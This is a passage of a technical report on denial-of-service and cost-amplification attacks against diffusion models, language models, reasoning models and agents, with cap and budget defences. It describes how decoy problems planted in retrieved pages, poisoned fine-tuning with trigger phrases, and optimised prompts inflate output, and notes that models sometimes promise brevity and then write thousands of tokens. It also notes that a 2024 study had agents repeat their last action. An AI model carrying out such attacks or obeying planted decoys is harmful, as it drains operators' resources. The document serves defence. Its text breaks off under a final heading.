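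This rule sets firm lower and upper limits on the number of passes. A 320-token answer has ten blocks, so it takes ten passes if every prediction reaches the confidence threshold. If none does, the model fills one position per pass and needs 320. Suppose a normal answer fills four positions per pass and takes 80 passes. An input that kept every prediction below the threshold would then have an amplification factor of 4, which could not go higher without a longer answer. A caller who can set the threshold can get the same effect without a special prompt by setting it too high for any prediction to reach.

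Gu and colleagues point out that attackers can cancel the savings from methods that adjust computation to the input. Their survey covers many attacks, including the one on neural ODEs, but its tables of representative attacks include none on a diffusion sampler or a diffusion language model. No attack of this kind on either appears to have been published. The risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it, and a cap on passes would contain it.

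### Flaws in image servers

Public advisories show that a single request can stop an image server, but the known cases don't involve large step counts, and two of them concern file uploads. A browser uploading a file separates the parts of the request with a string of characters called a boundary. NVD's *CVE-2024-10935* (2025) describes how version 1.10.0 of stable-diffusion-webui, a popular program for running image models, mishandled boundaries with too many extra characters at the end. An attacker without an account could send such a request to use up the server's resources and make it unavailable to everyone.

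InvokeAI, another image program, had the same flaw in its image upload endpoint. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-10821* (2025), the malformed boundary sent the server into an infinite loop. The record lists all versions up to 5.0.2 as affected and, as of May 2026, gives no fix. As with vLLM's flaws, the two records classify the same mistake differently, with CWE-770 for stable-diffusion-webui and CWE-400 for InvokeAI.

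In both programs, the damage happens while the server is reading the request, before any denoising. Limits on steps, images or resolution would not help, because the server never gets as far as checking them. The operator needs corrected upload code, or a proxy that rejects malformed requests before they reach the server.

The cause is less clear in the third case. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1458* (2026) reports that an invalid request to the image-generation address of imaginAIry 15.0.0 made the server process stop and print "KILLED" in the terminal. Operating systems often kill programs that use too much memory, so an oversized image or batch is a possible cause. But the record doesn't describe what was invalid about the request or mention steps.

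No public advisory about an excessive step count seems to exist. The closest known case is vLLM's missing maximum for n, which OSV also lists. The lack of an advisory is weak evidence that image servers are safe from such requests, because a server that runs 1,000 steps when a caller requests them is working as designed and usually stays up, so there may be no crash to report.

A model's training doesn't always limit the number of sampling steps. If a model was trained with 1,000 noise levels, a sampler may reject a request for more than 1,000 steps. But other models treat the noise level as continuous, so a sampler can divide the same path into as many steps as the caller requests. Even a limit of 1,000 is more than thirty times the 30 steps in the ordinary request above. The server should therefore set its own maximum number of steps for each model. Before starting a request, it should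 also estimate the total compute by multiplying images, steps and passes, and adjusting for resolution and frames.

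## What makes a model write far more than the task needs?

Unlike the number of sampling steps, the length of a language model's reply is rarely fixed in advance, because it depends on when the model produces an end marker. A crafted prompt, altered training data or the model's own repetition can make the end marker less likely, which makes the output longer.

### Stopping as a probability

If a model has the same chance p of picking the end marker at every step, its average reply is 1/p tokens long. When p is one in 500, replies average 500 tokens. When p falls to one in 5,000, they average 5,000 tokens, even though the chance of continuing at each step has risen only from 99.8% to 99.98%.

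An output cap of B tokens lowers the average to (1 − (1 − p)^B) / p. The table uses a cap of 4,096.

| Chance of stopping at each step | Average length without a cap | Average length with the cap | Replies that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,796 | 44% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50,000 | 3,933 | 92% |

From the first row to the last, the uncapped average grows a hundredfold, but the capped average grows less than eightfold. An experiment with this cap would greatly understate the change in stopping probability.

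In real models, p varies. The end marker is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence and much more likely once the answer looks complete. An attacker therefore only has to lower the end marker's probability at the few points where the reply would normally end, or keep the text from reaching such a point.

### Early attacks and the access they needed

Research on this kind of attack began in 2021, when Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. Some methods for finding them use the network's internal activations. Others use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the inputs that have used the most energy or time so far, so the attacker only needs to send inputs and measure what each one uses. Dong, Zhang and colleagues explain in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*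 (2024) that sponge examples work poorly on modern chat models, which have a different architecture and cope better with misspelt words.

Dong and colleagues' own attack, Engorgio, targets the end marker directly, but the attacker needs a full copy of the model. The search adds up the end marker's probability at every position in the text and adjusts the prompt to lower the total. It also favours prompts that fit the text expected to follow, because otherwise the real output soon departs from that text.

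The tests covered 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Six were base models, which have learned only to continue text. With Engorgio prompts, their outputs reached about 90% or more of the maximum length, compared with 0 to 40% for normal prompts. On the other seven models, which were trained to follow instructions, Engorgio prompts produced outputs up to 13 times as long as the comparison prompts did.

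Verbose images, from January 2024, apply the same idea to pictures. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice delay the end marker when a model describes it. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) puts the increase in length at 7.9 to 8.6 times. The attacker again needs access to the model's internals to calculate how each change to the image affects the output.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed the model instead of its input. They first sent seven models 125 plain requests for long outputs, such as counting to a large number. Replies averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens, though some output limits were as high as 16,384. Gao and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, because a model rarely writes much more than the longest of those answers.

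Fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service removed this restriction for less than a dollar. The training set had ten examples, one of which had a repetitive answer as long as the service's maximum output. When asked to repeat something, the fine-tuned model wrote 16,384 tokens on average, compared with 488.9 for a version trained on ten clean examples. Its replies to ordinary questions kept the same length and quality, so a routine test would probably have missed the change.

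The attacker in this case has to supply training data. Someone who publishes a whole model can also remove the end marker from the poisoned examples and link the behaviour to a trigger phrase. The model then works normally until the phrase appears in a prompt.

### Prompts that keep a model reconsidering

Suppressing the end marker over thousands of tokens is difficult because a single unexpected token can redirect the text. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by targeting the first few words of the reply. The attack adds a 20-token prefix to an ordinary question, which makes the reply likely to open with a short phrase of doubt. A model trained to reason step by step then tends to keep checking and revising.

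The search for a prefix also aims to strengthen the influence of the opening phrase after later words such as "wait" and "however". Its third aim is to spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, so that the text doesn't settle on an answer. The opening phrase matters most. On its own it raised one model's average output to 8,088 tokens, and all three aims together raised it to 13,346.

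Miao and colleagues also prove a version of the stopping formula that doesn't need a constant p. Suppose the opening phrase has M tokens, and the chance of stopping after it never exceeds q. Replies that begin with the phrase then have an average length of at least:

M + (1 − (1 − q)^(B − M)) / q

With a 10-token phrase, a q of one in 5,000 and a cap of 16,384, this comes to about 4,820 tokens. If half of all replies begin with the phrase, the overall average is at least half of that, or 2,410. The proof assumes that the search's other two aims lower q, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

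The table shows the average number of output tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with output capped at 16,384 tokens. The black-box version of the attack doesn't use the model's weights or gradients, but its scoring relies on token probabilities, which some services don't return.

| Model | Normal | Attack with full access | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | 424 | 13,346 | 7,847 |
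| QwQ-32b | 991 | 3,298 | 3,150 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 1,980 | 1,183 |

The paper's headline figure, replies 31.5 times as long, comes from R1-7b, the smallest of the three models. The same attack made QwQ-32b's replies only 3.3 times as long. It also cut R1-7b's accuracy on a harder set of maths problems from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because replies often reached the cap before giving a final answer.

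The effect on commercial services was smaller. Miao and colleagues sent prefixes made for the open models to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek-R1's output grew by 24% on GSM8K, and o3's grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 across three sets of maths problems.

They then ran the black-box search on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its output rose from 240 to 2,860 tokens on GSM8K, or 11.9 times, and from 5,980 to 15,316 on a set of computing tasks, or 2.6 times. The increase on the computing tasks still cost more, because it added over 9,300 tokens per task, compared with about 2,600 on GSM8K.

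The attack is weaker on models that don't write out their reasoning. Much of the extra text can be reasoning that the user never sees, which is one reason to limit reasoning separately.

### Attacks through an ordinary account

The attack in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lengthens a model's reply by expanding the question. A helper model splits the question into many sub-questions and expands each one. The resulting prompt asks for a detailed answer to every sub-question, but also includes a misleading request for brevity so that the model's safeguards don't cut the reply short. Other models then revise the wording until the target answers nearly all the sub-questions. The attacker only needs to send prompts and read the replies.

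The tests covered 11 models, including GPT-4o. Many of the results exactly equal the cap, which was 16,384 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 8,192 for most of the others. To see why, Zhang and colleagues compared the end marker's score with that of the highest-scoring token at each step. With the larger questions, the end marker took longer to become the highest-scoring token, but some tendency to stop remained until the researchers revised the wording.

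Prompts designed to make one model write long outputs often worked on other models too. One made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made GPT-4o write the full 16,384 tokens, but GPT-4o mini wrote only 10.

The paper's best-known figure is an increase of more than 250 times in response time, measured on a simulated server for the most affected of four models. The increase for the least affected model was about 20 times. Outputs were only seven to ten times as long as those for normal requests. Even that ratio isn't strictly an amplification factor, because a prompt with dozens of sub-questions is a larger task than the ordinary questions it was compared with.

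*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for short prompts that cause long replies without asking for them. There are far too many possible 20-token prompts to test them all, so the search represents each one with 20 numbers. It converts the numbers into tokens using a public model's vocabulary, sends the prompt and counts the tokens in the reply. It then uses the prompts that got the longest replies to choose which ones to try next.

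Li and colleagues tested eight models through a commercial interface in June and July 2025, with output capped at 4,096 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two others, the search used 10,000 tokens to find a prompt whose output reached the cap. For the other four, it used up to 100,000. At the time, a search cost about two cents for DeepSeek-R1 and ten cents for Gemini.

A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two full-length replies, so pushing these models to the cap can't have been hard. A reply of 4,096 tokens isn't extraordinary for a reasoning model, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro normally used more than that on Miao and colleagues' computing tasks, but that is long for a prompt of 20 almost random tokens. When Li and colleagues sent prompts made for one model to unrelated models, most replies were shorter than 800 tokens.

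Because the prompts transfer so weakly, an attacker usually has to search again for each model. The exception was a group of models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, where the prompts often still worked. The attack also failed on many older models, such as Llama 2, which Li and colleagues say is because those models can't write long enough replies. The ability to write longer replies is useful to customers, but it also lets an attacker trigger longer outputs.

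Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random each pick is, doesn't reliably prevent overlong outputs. Li and colleagues found that higher temperatures made outputs longer, while Miao and colleagues found that R1-7b's average output fell from 14,984 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 to 8,356 at 1.0. Both results are possible because a higher temperature brings the tokens' probabilities closer together. The end marker becomes less likely if it was the likely next token, but more likely if an attack had made it very unlikely.

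### A patch in the corner of a video

Verbose images have almost no effect on video models, which combine information from many frames and so average out small changes. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by replacing one corner of every frame with a visible patch. The attacker needs full access to the model to make the patch, but the same patch then works on new videos without further calculation.

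The tests used three open models and no commercial service. In one test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about driving videos. Video-LLaVA normally replied in two tokens, but with the patch it wrote an average of 411, about 205 times as many. Its response time rose from 0.38 seconds to 11.47 seconds. A 411-token reply would be ordinary in a chat window, but an eleven-second delay could be dangerous in a system that decides when a driver should take over.

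The patch worked less well on material unlike the videos it was made from. A patch made from driving videos caused another model to write 487 tokens on different driving videos, but only 63 on a general set. The exact factors also call for some caution, because the paper reports averages of 395, 173 and 487 tokens for a third model, Qwen3-VL, in three experiments on the same driving dataset without explaining the differences.

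### How the cap shapes the reported factors

The largest factor an experiment can measure is the cap divided by the normal length. The table compares this maximum with three of the reported results.

| Study | Model | Cap | Normal tokens | Tokens under attack | Factor | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16,384 | 489 | 16,384 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Miao and colleagues | R1-7b | 16,384 | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
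| Tang and colleagues | Video-LLaVA | 512 | 2 | 411 | 205 | 256 |

The video attack has the shortest output but by far the highest factor, because the normal answer is so short. On general questions, the attack produced more text, 463 tokens on average, but the factor was only about 15 because the same model normally answered them in about 31 tokens.

GPT-4o's output reached the token cap, so it might have been much longer without one. For an operator, the cap is the longest a single output can be. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the poisoned GPT-4o could have written only about twice its normal length.

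Capping output length reduces the extra load from an attack but doesn't eliminate it. Miao and colleagues simulated a server where a tenth of the requests were attacks and found that an average of 17.4 requests ran at once. A cap of 8,192 tokens lowered the average to 6.2, compared with 2.2 without the attack.

### Long outputs from plain requests

Users can get very long outputs by asking in plain language, without an optimised prompt. BenchOverflow, a benchmark by Feiglin and colleagues, measures this with nine types of request, including requests for a fixed number of items, the full text of a book, or a story with no end. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and was instructed to make them draw long outputs, so they aren't evidence of what users typically send.

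The tests covered six small open models and three commercial ones: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered 100 prompts of each type four times, with each reply capped at 5,000 tokens. For comparison, it also answered 100 prompts from a public collection of conversations. All nine prompt types produced longer replies than these ordinary prompts. Replies reached the cap most often when the request set an extreme length, or asked for text that takes many tokens to write, such as thousands of numbers spelt out as words.

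Similar requests by Gao and colleagues in 2024 produced average lengths below 2,000 tokens. The prompts and models were different, but the newer result suggests that models now tend to write longer replies. Some of the extra length is what the user wanted. Someone who asks for 1,200 quiz questions needs a long answer, and a reply that stops at 5,000 tokens is probably too short.

Refusing a request doesn't always save tokens. GPT-5 refused 73% of requests to list everything in a huge category, and refusals of such requests were often short. For other types of request, several models declined the task and then wrote thousands of tokens, sometimes after saying they would give a short version.

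Models also differ widely in output length on the ordinary prompts, when nobody is trying to get a long answer. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and GPT-5 averaged 1,933. Part of this gap may be reasoning tokens, since Feiglin and colleagues used the providers' own counts. But GPT-5 gave a full answer only slightly more often, 93.2% of the time compared with 90.2% for Claude Sonnet.

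A one-sentence reminder to be concise reduced GPT-5's average to 1,365 tokens with no loss of quality. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 647 tokens to 51, but the share of full answers fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. The reminder did little to shorten replies to requests for text that takes many tokens to write.

The three commercial models that BenchOverflow tested are newer than most of those in the attack studies, but their makers have since released stronger ones. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

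### Repetition without an attacker

Models can also get stuck in self-reinforcing loops during normal use. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes research that traces these loops partly to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. This copying helps a model follow examples in a prompt but can also keep a loop going. Other work in the survey treats repetition as a fallback, where copying earlier text becomes the most probable option when no continuation is clearly good.

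If p, the chance of stopping, stayed constant, every reply would end eventually, but a loop can make p fall with each repetition. Suppose the chance of stopping is 20% after the first copy of a sentence and halves with each further copy. The chance of never stopping is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 65%. These numbers are made up, but they show how a model that often stops at the first opportunity can still run until it reaches the cap.

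Gao and colleagues' poisoning experiments fit this explanation. One training example of endless repetition made GPT-4o mini write 16,384 tokens. The model averaged only 1,433 tokens when the poisoned example was a long article, and 157 when it was a long program. A model can continue a loop by copying, but it needs new content for every sentence of an article.

Developers can try to reduce looping during training. One method penalises repeated tokens, though later research in the survey suggests this may not fully correct the probabilities. Another randomly hides repeated words from the model so that it relies less on copying. These studies explain how loops sustain themselves, but they don't measure how often loops occur in deployed services. An operator can estimate that from its own logs by counting the replies that reached the cap and checking how many end in repeated text.

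## Why does hidden reasoning need its own limit?

A very long visible reply is easy to notice, but users often can't see reasoning tokens. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of a response with 348 output tokens, 312 of them for reasoning. The user would see an answer of about 36 tokens, but the account holder would pay for all 348.

If the reasoning in that example grew to 31,200 tokens, the same short answer would cost about ninety times as much and take much longer to arrive. Neither a limit on the length of the displayed text nor a test of whether the answer is right would catch this. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, whose final answers can be correct after a very expensive run.

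### Side problems in retrieved text

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, first published February 2025) showed how an outsider can cause this. The attack targets applications that read web pages, documents or code written by other people. The attacker adds a demanding decoy problem, unrelated to anything the user will ask, to one of these sources. When the application retrieves that source, the model solves the decoy in its reasoning and then answers the user's question.

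Problems that people find easier can make better decoys. Across three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest when a problem has many small steps they can check, because they keep finding mistakes and going back. Most of the experiments used Markov decision processes, which are planning problems with many steps of this kind.

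The answer also must not mention the decoy. Models tended to ignore a plain instruction to solve the decoy silently, so the attack adds a pretext that the solution affects some trivial detail of the reply. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1 used when the same general-purpose decoy was added to five sets of questions.

| Questions | Normal | With decoy | Added | Factor | Accuracy |
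|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 | 100% → 100% |
| Current facts (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 | 91% → 95% |
| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 | 34% → 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 | 56% → 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 | 74% → 72% |

The decoy adds roughly 7,000 tokens whatever the question is. The paper's headline factor of 46 is high mainly because o1 normally needs little reasoning for the short passages. At $10 per million output tokens, the decoy costs about seven cents each time the application retrieves the page, so the total cost depends on how often that happens.

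Kumar and colleagues tested nine models this way. Accuracy on the factual questions mostly held, but eight models did worse on the murder mysteries with the decoy, by 2 to 14 percentage points. Each model answered only about fifty mysteries, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the decoy somewhat reduces accuracy on questions that need careful reasoning.

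An attacker who knows which page the application will read can tie the decoy to the page's topic. With an optimised version of this decoy, GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA rose from about 560 tokens to 15,500, while its accuracy stayed at 86%. Some of its answers contained traces of the decoy, which a careful reader might notice.

Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts flagged none of the attacks. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text cut reasoning with the general decoy to 250 tokens, below the normal 540, but the model still used 820 with the woven-in decoy. Asking a model to keep only the relevant text removed the extra reasoning for woven-in decoys but not for general ones. Both methods also appeared to reduce accuracy, though this test doesn't measure accuracy reliably, because the unprotected model scored 60% without the attack and 100% with it.

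### What later work found

*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the original decoy often failed on a stronger model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it increased o3's output only from 757 to 787 tokens, but increased the smaller o3-mini's from 822 to 9,096. Two open models also wrote much longer outputs on a harder set of programming tasks, but their accuracy fell from about 65% to 15%, which users would soon notice. These tasks didn't involve retrieved documents, so an unrelated problem may have been easier to recognise as out of place.

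ExtendAttack puts the extra work in the question by replacing some characters with numbers written in various bases, which the model has to decode before it can read the question. The attacker can send such a prompt directly or plant the encoded text in a page that an application will retrieve.

The tests covered o3, o3-mini and the open models QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B on two sets of programming tasks and two of competition maths problems. Output grew by a factor of 1.1 to 3.7. On HumanEval, o3 wrote 2.5 times as many tokens and its accuracy barely changed. On the maths problems, accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points in all eight comparisons. Because the task stays the same, these are true amplification factors, and they are much lower than OverThink's.

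Kumar and colleagues have since extended their tests to models released up to mid-2026. With the general decoy, GPT-5 used about 1.7 times as many reasoning tokens as o3-mini, although the two use the same number on ordinary FreshQA questions. Claude Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable, at least to this decoy.

The later tests also included coding agents, with the decoy in a project's files or in a "skill", a set of instructions that a user installs. The worst case was OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, whose reasoning rose from 722 to 9,175 tokens. In Claude Code, reasoning rose only from 225 to 622 tokens, but other output rose from 2,495 to 10,545 because the agent wrote extra program files to solve the decoy. All the finished programs passed their tests. A limit on reasoning alone would have missed most of the excess in Claude Code,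 so an agent also needs a limit on its total output.

The decoy can also be text that a robot sees through its camera. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, a 2026 paper, reports that arbitrary text didn't reliably slow the robot's model down, but text that seemed to call for more reasoning did.

### Puzzles from an ordinary account

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a simpler attacker, who has an ordinary account and writes the whole prompt. They trained a model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. Better puzzles would have taken longer to test on the target, up to 191 seconds per query, so they used a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from a model's internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds.

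The tests covered ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models wrote an average of 18,759 output tokens in response to puzzles of up to 256 tokens. The paper's headline ratio of 286.7 is output tokens divided by input tokens for even shorter puzzles, so it isn't an amplification factor. The table compares the 18,759-token average with what the same models wrote for other kinds of question.

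| Comparison | Average output tokens | Puzzles' output relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1,158 | 16 times |
| Trick questions (SimpleBench) | 4,267 | 4.4 times |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 11,926 | 1.6 times |

An attacker could therefore do more than half as much damage per request by pasting in published competition problems. The puzzles are also hard to filter out because it is legitimate to send a reasoning model a puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning. Two detectors, one for prompts and one for the start of the output, together flagged only 1.6% of the puzzles on Qwen3-32B.

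Accuracy matters less in this attack because the attacker doesn't need the answer. It matters if someone uses the method on another person's question, and the method did poorly in that setting. When Kumar and colleagues compared it with OverThink on o1, it increased reasoning only from 920 to 1,100 tokens and reduced accuracy from 100% to 80%.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

The same experiments show how much models reason when nobody is attacking them. Each SimpleQA question asks for a single fact, so there is usually little to work out. Kimi-K2, which doesn't reason before answering, used 48 tokens on average. Claude 4.5 used 401, GPT-5 used 1,232 and Nemotron-3, an open model from Nvidia, used 4,464.

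Nemotron-3's token usage also varied greatly between attempts at the same question. Liu and colleagues ran each question three times, and the longest run exceeded the shortest by about 7,700 tokens on average, compared with about 130 for Claude 4.5. An operator who tests each question only once could badly underestimate how many tokens a model like Nemotron-3 uses.

These counts don't show how much of the reasoning was wasted, because some of it may have helped the models recall the right fact. Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy, and the table gives their results for ordinary prompts.

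| Model | HumanEval tokens | HumanEval accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 757 | 97.6% | 7,407 | 86.7% |
| o3-mini | 822 | 93.3% | 6,255 | 80.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,892 | 95.1% | 13,691 | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,361 | 98.2% | 12,090 | 81.7% |

On the 164 programming tasks, Qwen3-32B wrote more than four times as many tokens as o3 but solved only one more. One task was to return the length of a piece of text, which Python does with a single built-in function. That function appeared almost immediately in the model's reasoning, which then went on to cover whether the function might fail and whether the user wanted something else, using 331 tokens in all.

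### Which controls are enforced

The usual way to reduce reasoning is an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. OpenAI describes it as guidance on how much the model should think, and Anthropic calls its version "soft guidance" that doesn't guarantee a token count. Anthropic says that effort also affects the length of the answer and the number of tool calls in Claude models.

Setting a model to low reasoning effort saves money but doesn't stop an attack. When Kumar and colleagues set o1 to low effort, the decoy raised its reasoning from 350 to 4,940 tokens. At high effort, reasoning rose from 810 to 10,180 tokens. The attack cost half as much at low effort, but it multiplied the reasoning tokens by slightly more, 14 times compared with about 13.

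The server does enforce the output cap, which OpenAI calls max_output_tokens and Anthropic calls max_tokens. In both cases, the cap applies to the combined total of reasoning and visible answer tokens. The table compares this cap with the other controls.

| Control | What it covers | Enforced? | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Reasoning, and in Claude all output | No | There is no fixed limit |
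| Output cap | Reasoning and answer in one request | Yes | Generation stops, perhaps before any answer |
| Reasoning budget (older Claude models) | Reasoning only | Documented as a maximum | Reasoning should end, leaving room for the answer |
| Task budget (Claude, in beta) | A whole agent loop | No | The model should already have wrapped up |
| Session budget (Claude agents) | Cost of one session | Yes | The session pauses |

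If reasoning uses up the whole output cap, the customer may get no visible answer. OpenAI's server then marks the response as incomplete, and the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. If the application automatically retries with a higher cap, the customer pays for the reasoning again, and if a decoy caused the problem, the retry will process it again.

A separate reasoning budget avoids this by reserving part of the cap for the answer. With a cap of 8,000 tokens and a reasoning budget of 7,000, at least 1,000 remain for the answer. Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation describes such a budget for older models. The budget normally has to be lower than the output cap, but it can exceed the cap when the model reasons between tool calls. The limit is then the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once.

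Newer Claude models determine how much reasoning to do, and callers can no longer set a budget for it. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, Claude Sonnet 5 rejects requests that include a reasoning budget. Reasoning also stays on when a request omits the reasoning setting, so upgrading a program that never enabled reasoning may add reasoning charges unless the caller explicitly disables it.

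A cap on each request doesn't limit an agent's total token use, because every request in the loop gets a new cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that shows the model how many tokens are left for the whole loop, including tool results, but the model can overrun it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a hard limit on a session's spending. Anthropic's platform adds up the session's token costs and pauses the session when they reach the amount the customer set.

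OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of reasoning tokens in each response. This number arrives with the finished response, or in the last part of a streamed one, too late to stop that request. An operator can still count it towards a user's daily budget or use it to detect that questions about one web page have become expensive.

### What a tight budget costs

Liu and colleagues simulated a server where a tenth of the requests were their puzzles and the rest were SimpleQA questions. The puzzles took up 64% of the computing time with a cap of 32,000 tokens and 27% with a cap of 4,000. But SimpleQA questions rarely need 4,000 tokens, so the simulation doesn't show how the lower cap would affect harder tasks.

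All four models in the earlier table averaged more than 6,000 tokens per AIME problem, so a cap of 4,000 would cut off many of their answers. The 2025 paper *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* studies a hidden flaw that keeps a model reasoning until it reaches the cap. Its main tests counted any output that reached 4,000 tokens as a successful attack. A further test raised the limit to 20,000, because a model might use more than 4,000 tokens on a hard problem even without an attack.

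OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first try its reasoning models, and adjust the number later. At $10 per million tokens, that allows up to 25 cents per request. A 25,000-token reserve is a sensible starting point for unknown tasks, but it is more than twenty times what models used on average for a short factual question in Liu and colleagues' tests.

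More reasoning doesn't reliably produce better answers (*When Reasoning Goes Astray*, 2026). On AIME, QwQ-32B used nearly twice as many tokens as o3 and got fewer answers right. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show how much accuracy QwQ-32B would lose if it had to stop sooner. Anthropic warns that reducing reasoning may lower quality on tasks that benefit from it, and advises developers to measure the effect on their own work.

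An operator can run the same questions at several effort levels and record accuracy, reasoning tokens and the share of answers that the cap cuts off. Easy and hard tasks need separate results, because an average over both could hide a large loss on the hard ones. If accuracy on easy tasks stays the same at low effort, the operator can use low effort and a small cap for them, and keep the larger cap for tasks that need it.

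## Why do tool-using agents keep calling tools?

An agent's model decides whether to call another tool based on the results so far, which outsiders often write. If those results include a statement that the job is half finished, another call is sensible. An attacker can therefore keep an agent working without an instruction that looks hostile. Agents also get stuck in loops when nobody is attacking them.

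### Why an output cap doesn't limit the whole run

Each turn of the loop gets a new output cap, so with a cap of M tokens and n turns, the limit on an agent's total output is:

output tokens ≤ n × M

At the example price of $10 per million output tokens, a reply capped at 16,384 tokens costs at most about 16 cents. An agent that takes 200 turns under the same cap could write up to 3.28 million tokens, which would cost $32.77. If nothing limits the number of turns, the cost of the run has no maximum.

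### How the input grows

The cap also leaves out the input, which is often the larger part of an agent's bill. On the first turn, the model reads c tokens, which include its instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message. Each turn then adds a tokens to the history, mostly the tool request and its result. If the software resends the whole history every time, turn t reads c + a(t − 1) tokens. Over T turns, the fixed part comes to T·c, and the history is a × (0 + 1 + … + (T − 1)), so:

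input tokens = T·c + a·T(T − 1)/2

With c = 2,000 and a = 1,000, an agent reads 65,000 tokens over 10 turns and 20.3 million over 200, about 312 times as many tokens for 20 times as many turns. The history accounts for 69% of the input over 10 turns and 98% over 200, so shortening the instructions would noticeably reduce the total in the first case but barely change it in the second.

The formula also means that a large result adds more tokens to the total the earlier it arrives. If the agent retrieves a 10,000-token document on the first of 200 turns, the model processes it again on each of the remaining 199, which adds about 2 million tokens. Retrieving the same document on turn 190 adds only 100,000.

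### What prompt caching changes

Most of each turn's input repeats the previous turn's input. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, or $5 to store them for five minutes and $0.20 to read them from the cache. The table applies these prices to the two runs above, excluding output charges and assuming that the earlier history is in the cache on every turn.

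| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 |
| 200 | 20,300,000 | $81.20 | $5.02 |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by 94%, but that run still costs more than 70 times as much as the short one. Even with caching, about four-fifths of the long run's cost comes from rereading old text. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price for cached text, depending on the model.

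The saving on a turn can also be lost if a tool takes more than five minutes to respond, because the stored history may expire and the software then has to store it again. On turn 200 of the example, that would raise the input cost from about 5 cents to $1. Claude Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token, cached or not, when a prompt is over 100,000 tokens. The example agent would cross that line on its hundredth turn.

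*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured the effect of caching on long agent tasks with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching reduced costs by 41 to 80%. Caching the whole context sometimes made responses slower, and the benefits were more consistent when the cache excluded tool results that change from call to call.

### Telling an agent to repeat itself

Early attacks on the loop used an instruction to the agent to repeat its last action. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 144 tasks in an emulator, where one language model simulated the tools and another ran the agent. The share of failed tasks rose from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

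These attacks put the instruction in the user's message. The researchers also built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheet files, and tried planting the instruction in the material the agents read. The loop attack succeeded against the email agent 90% of the time when the instruction came from the user, but only 20% when it came in an email. For the spreadsheet agent, the rates were 85% and 0%.

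Asking the model whether an instruction was harmful never detected the loop attack, but asking whether it would deliberately cause a malfunction detected 20% of the complete prompts. *Breaking Agents* tested models that are now very old, and it measured failed tasks, not tokens or money. A failed task also gives the user an obvious reason to investigate, whereas later attacks try to let the task succeed.

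### A tool that holds back its result

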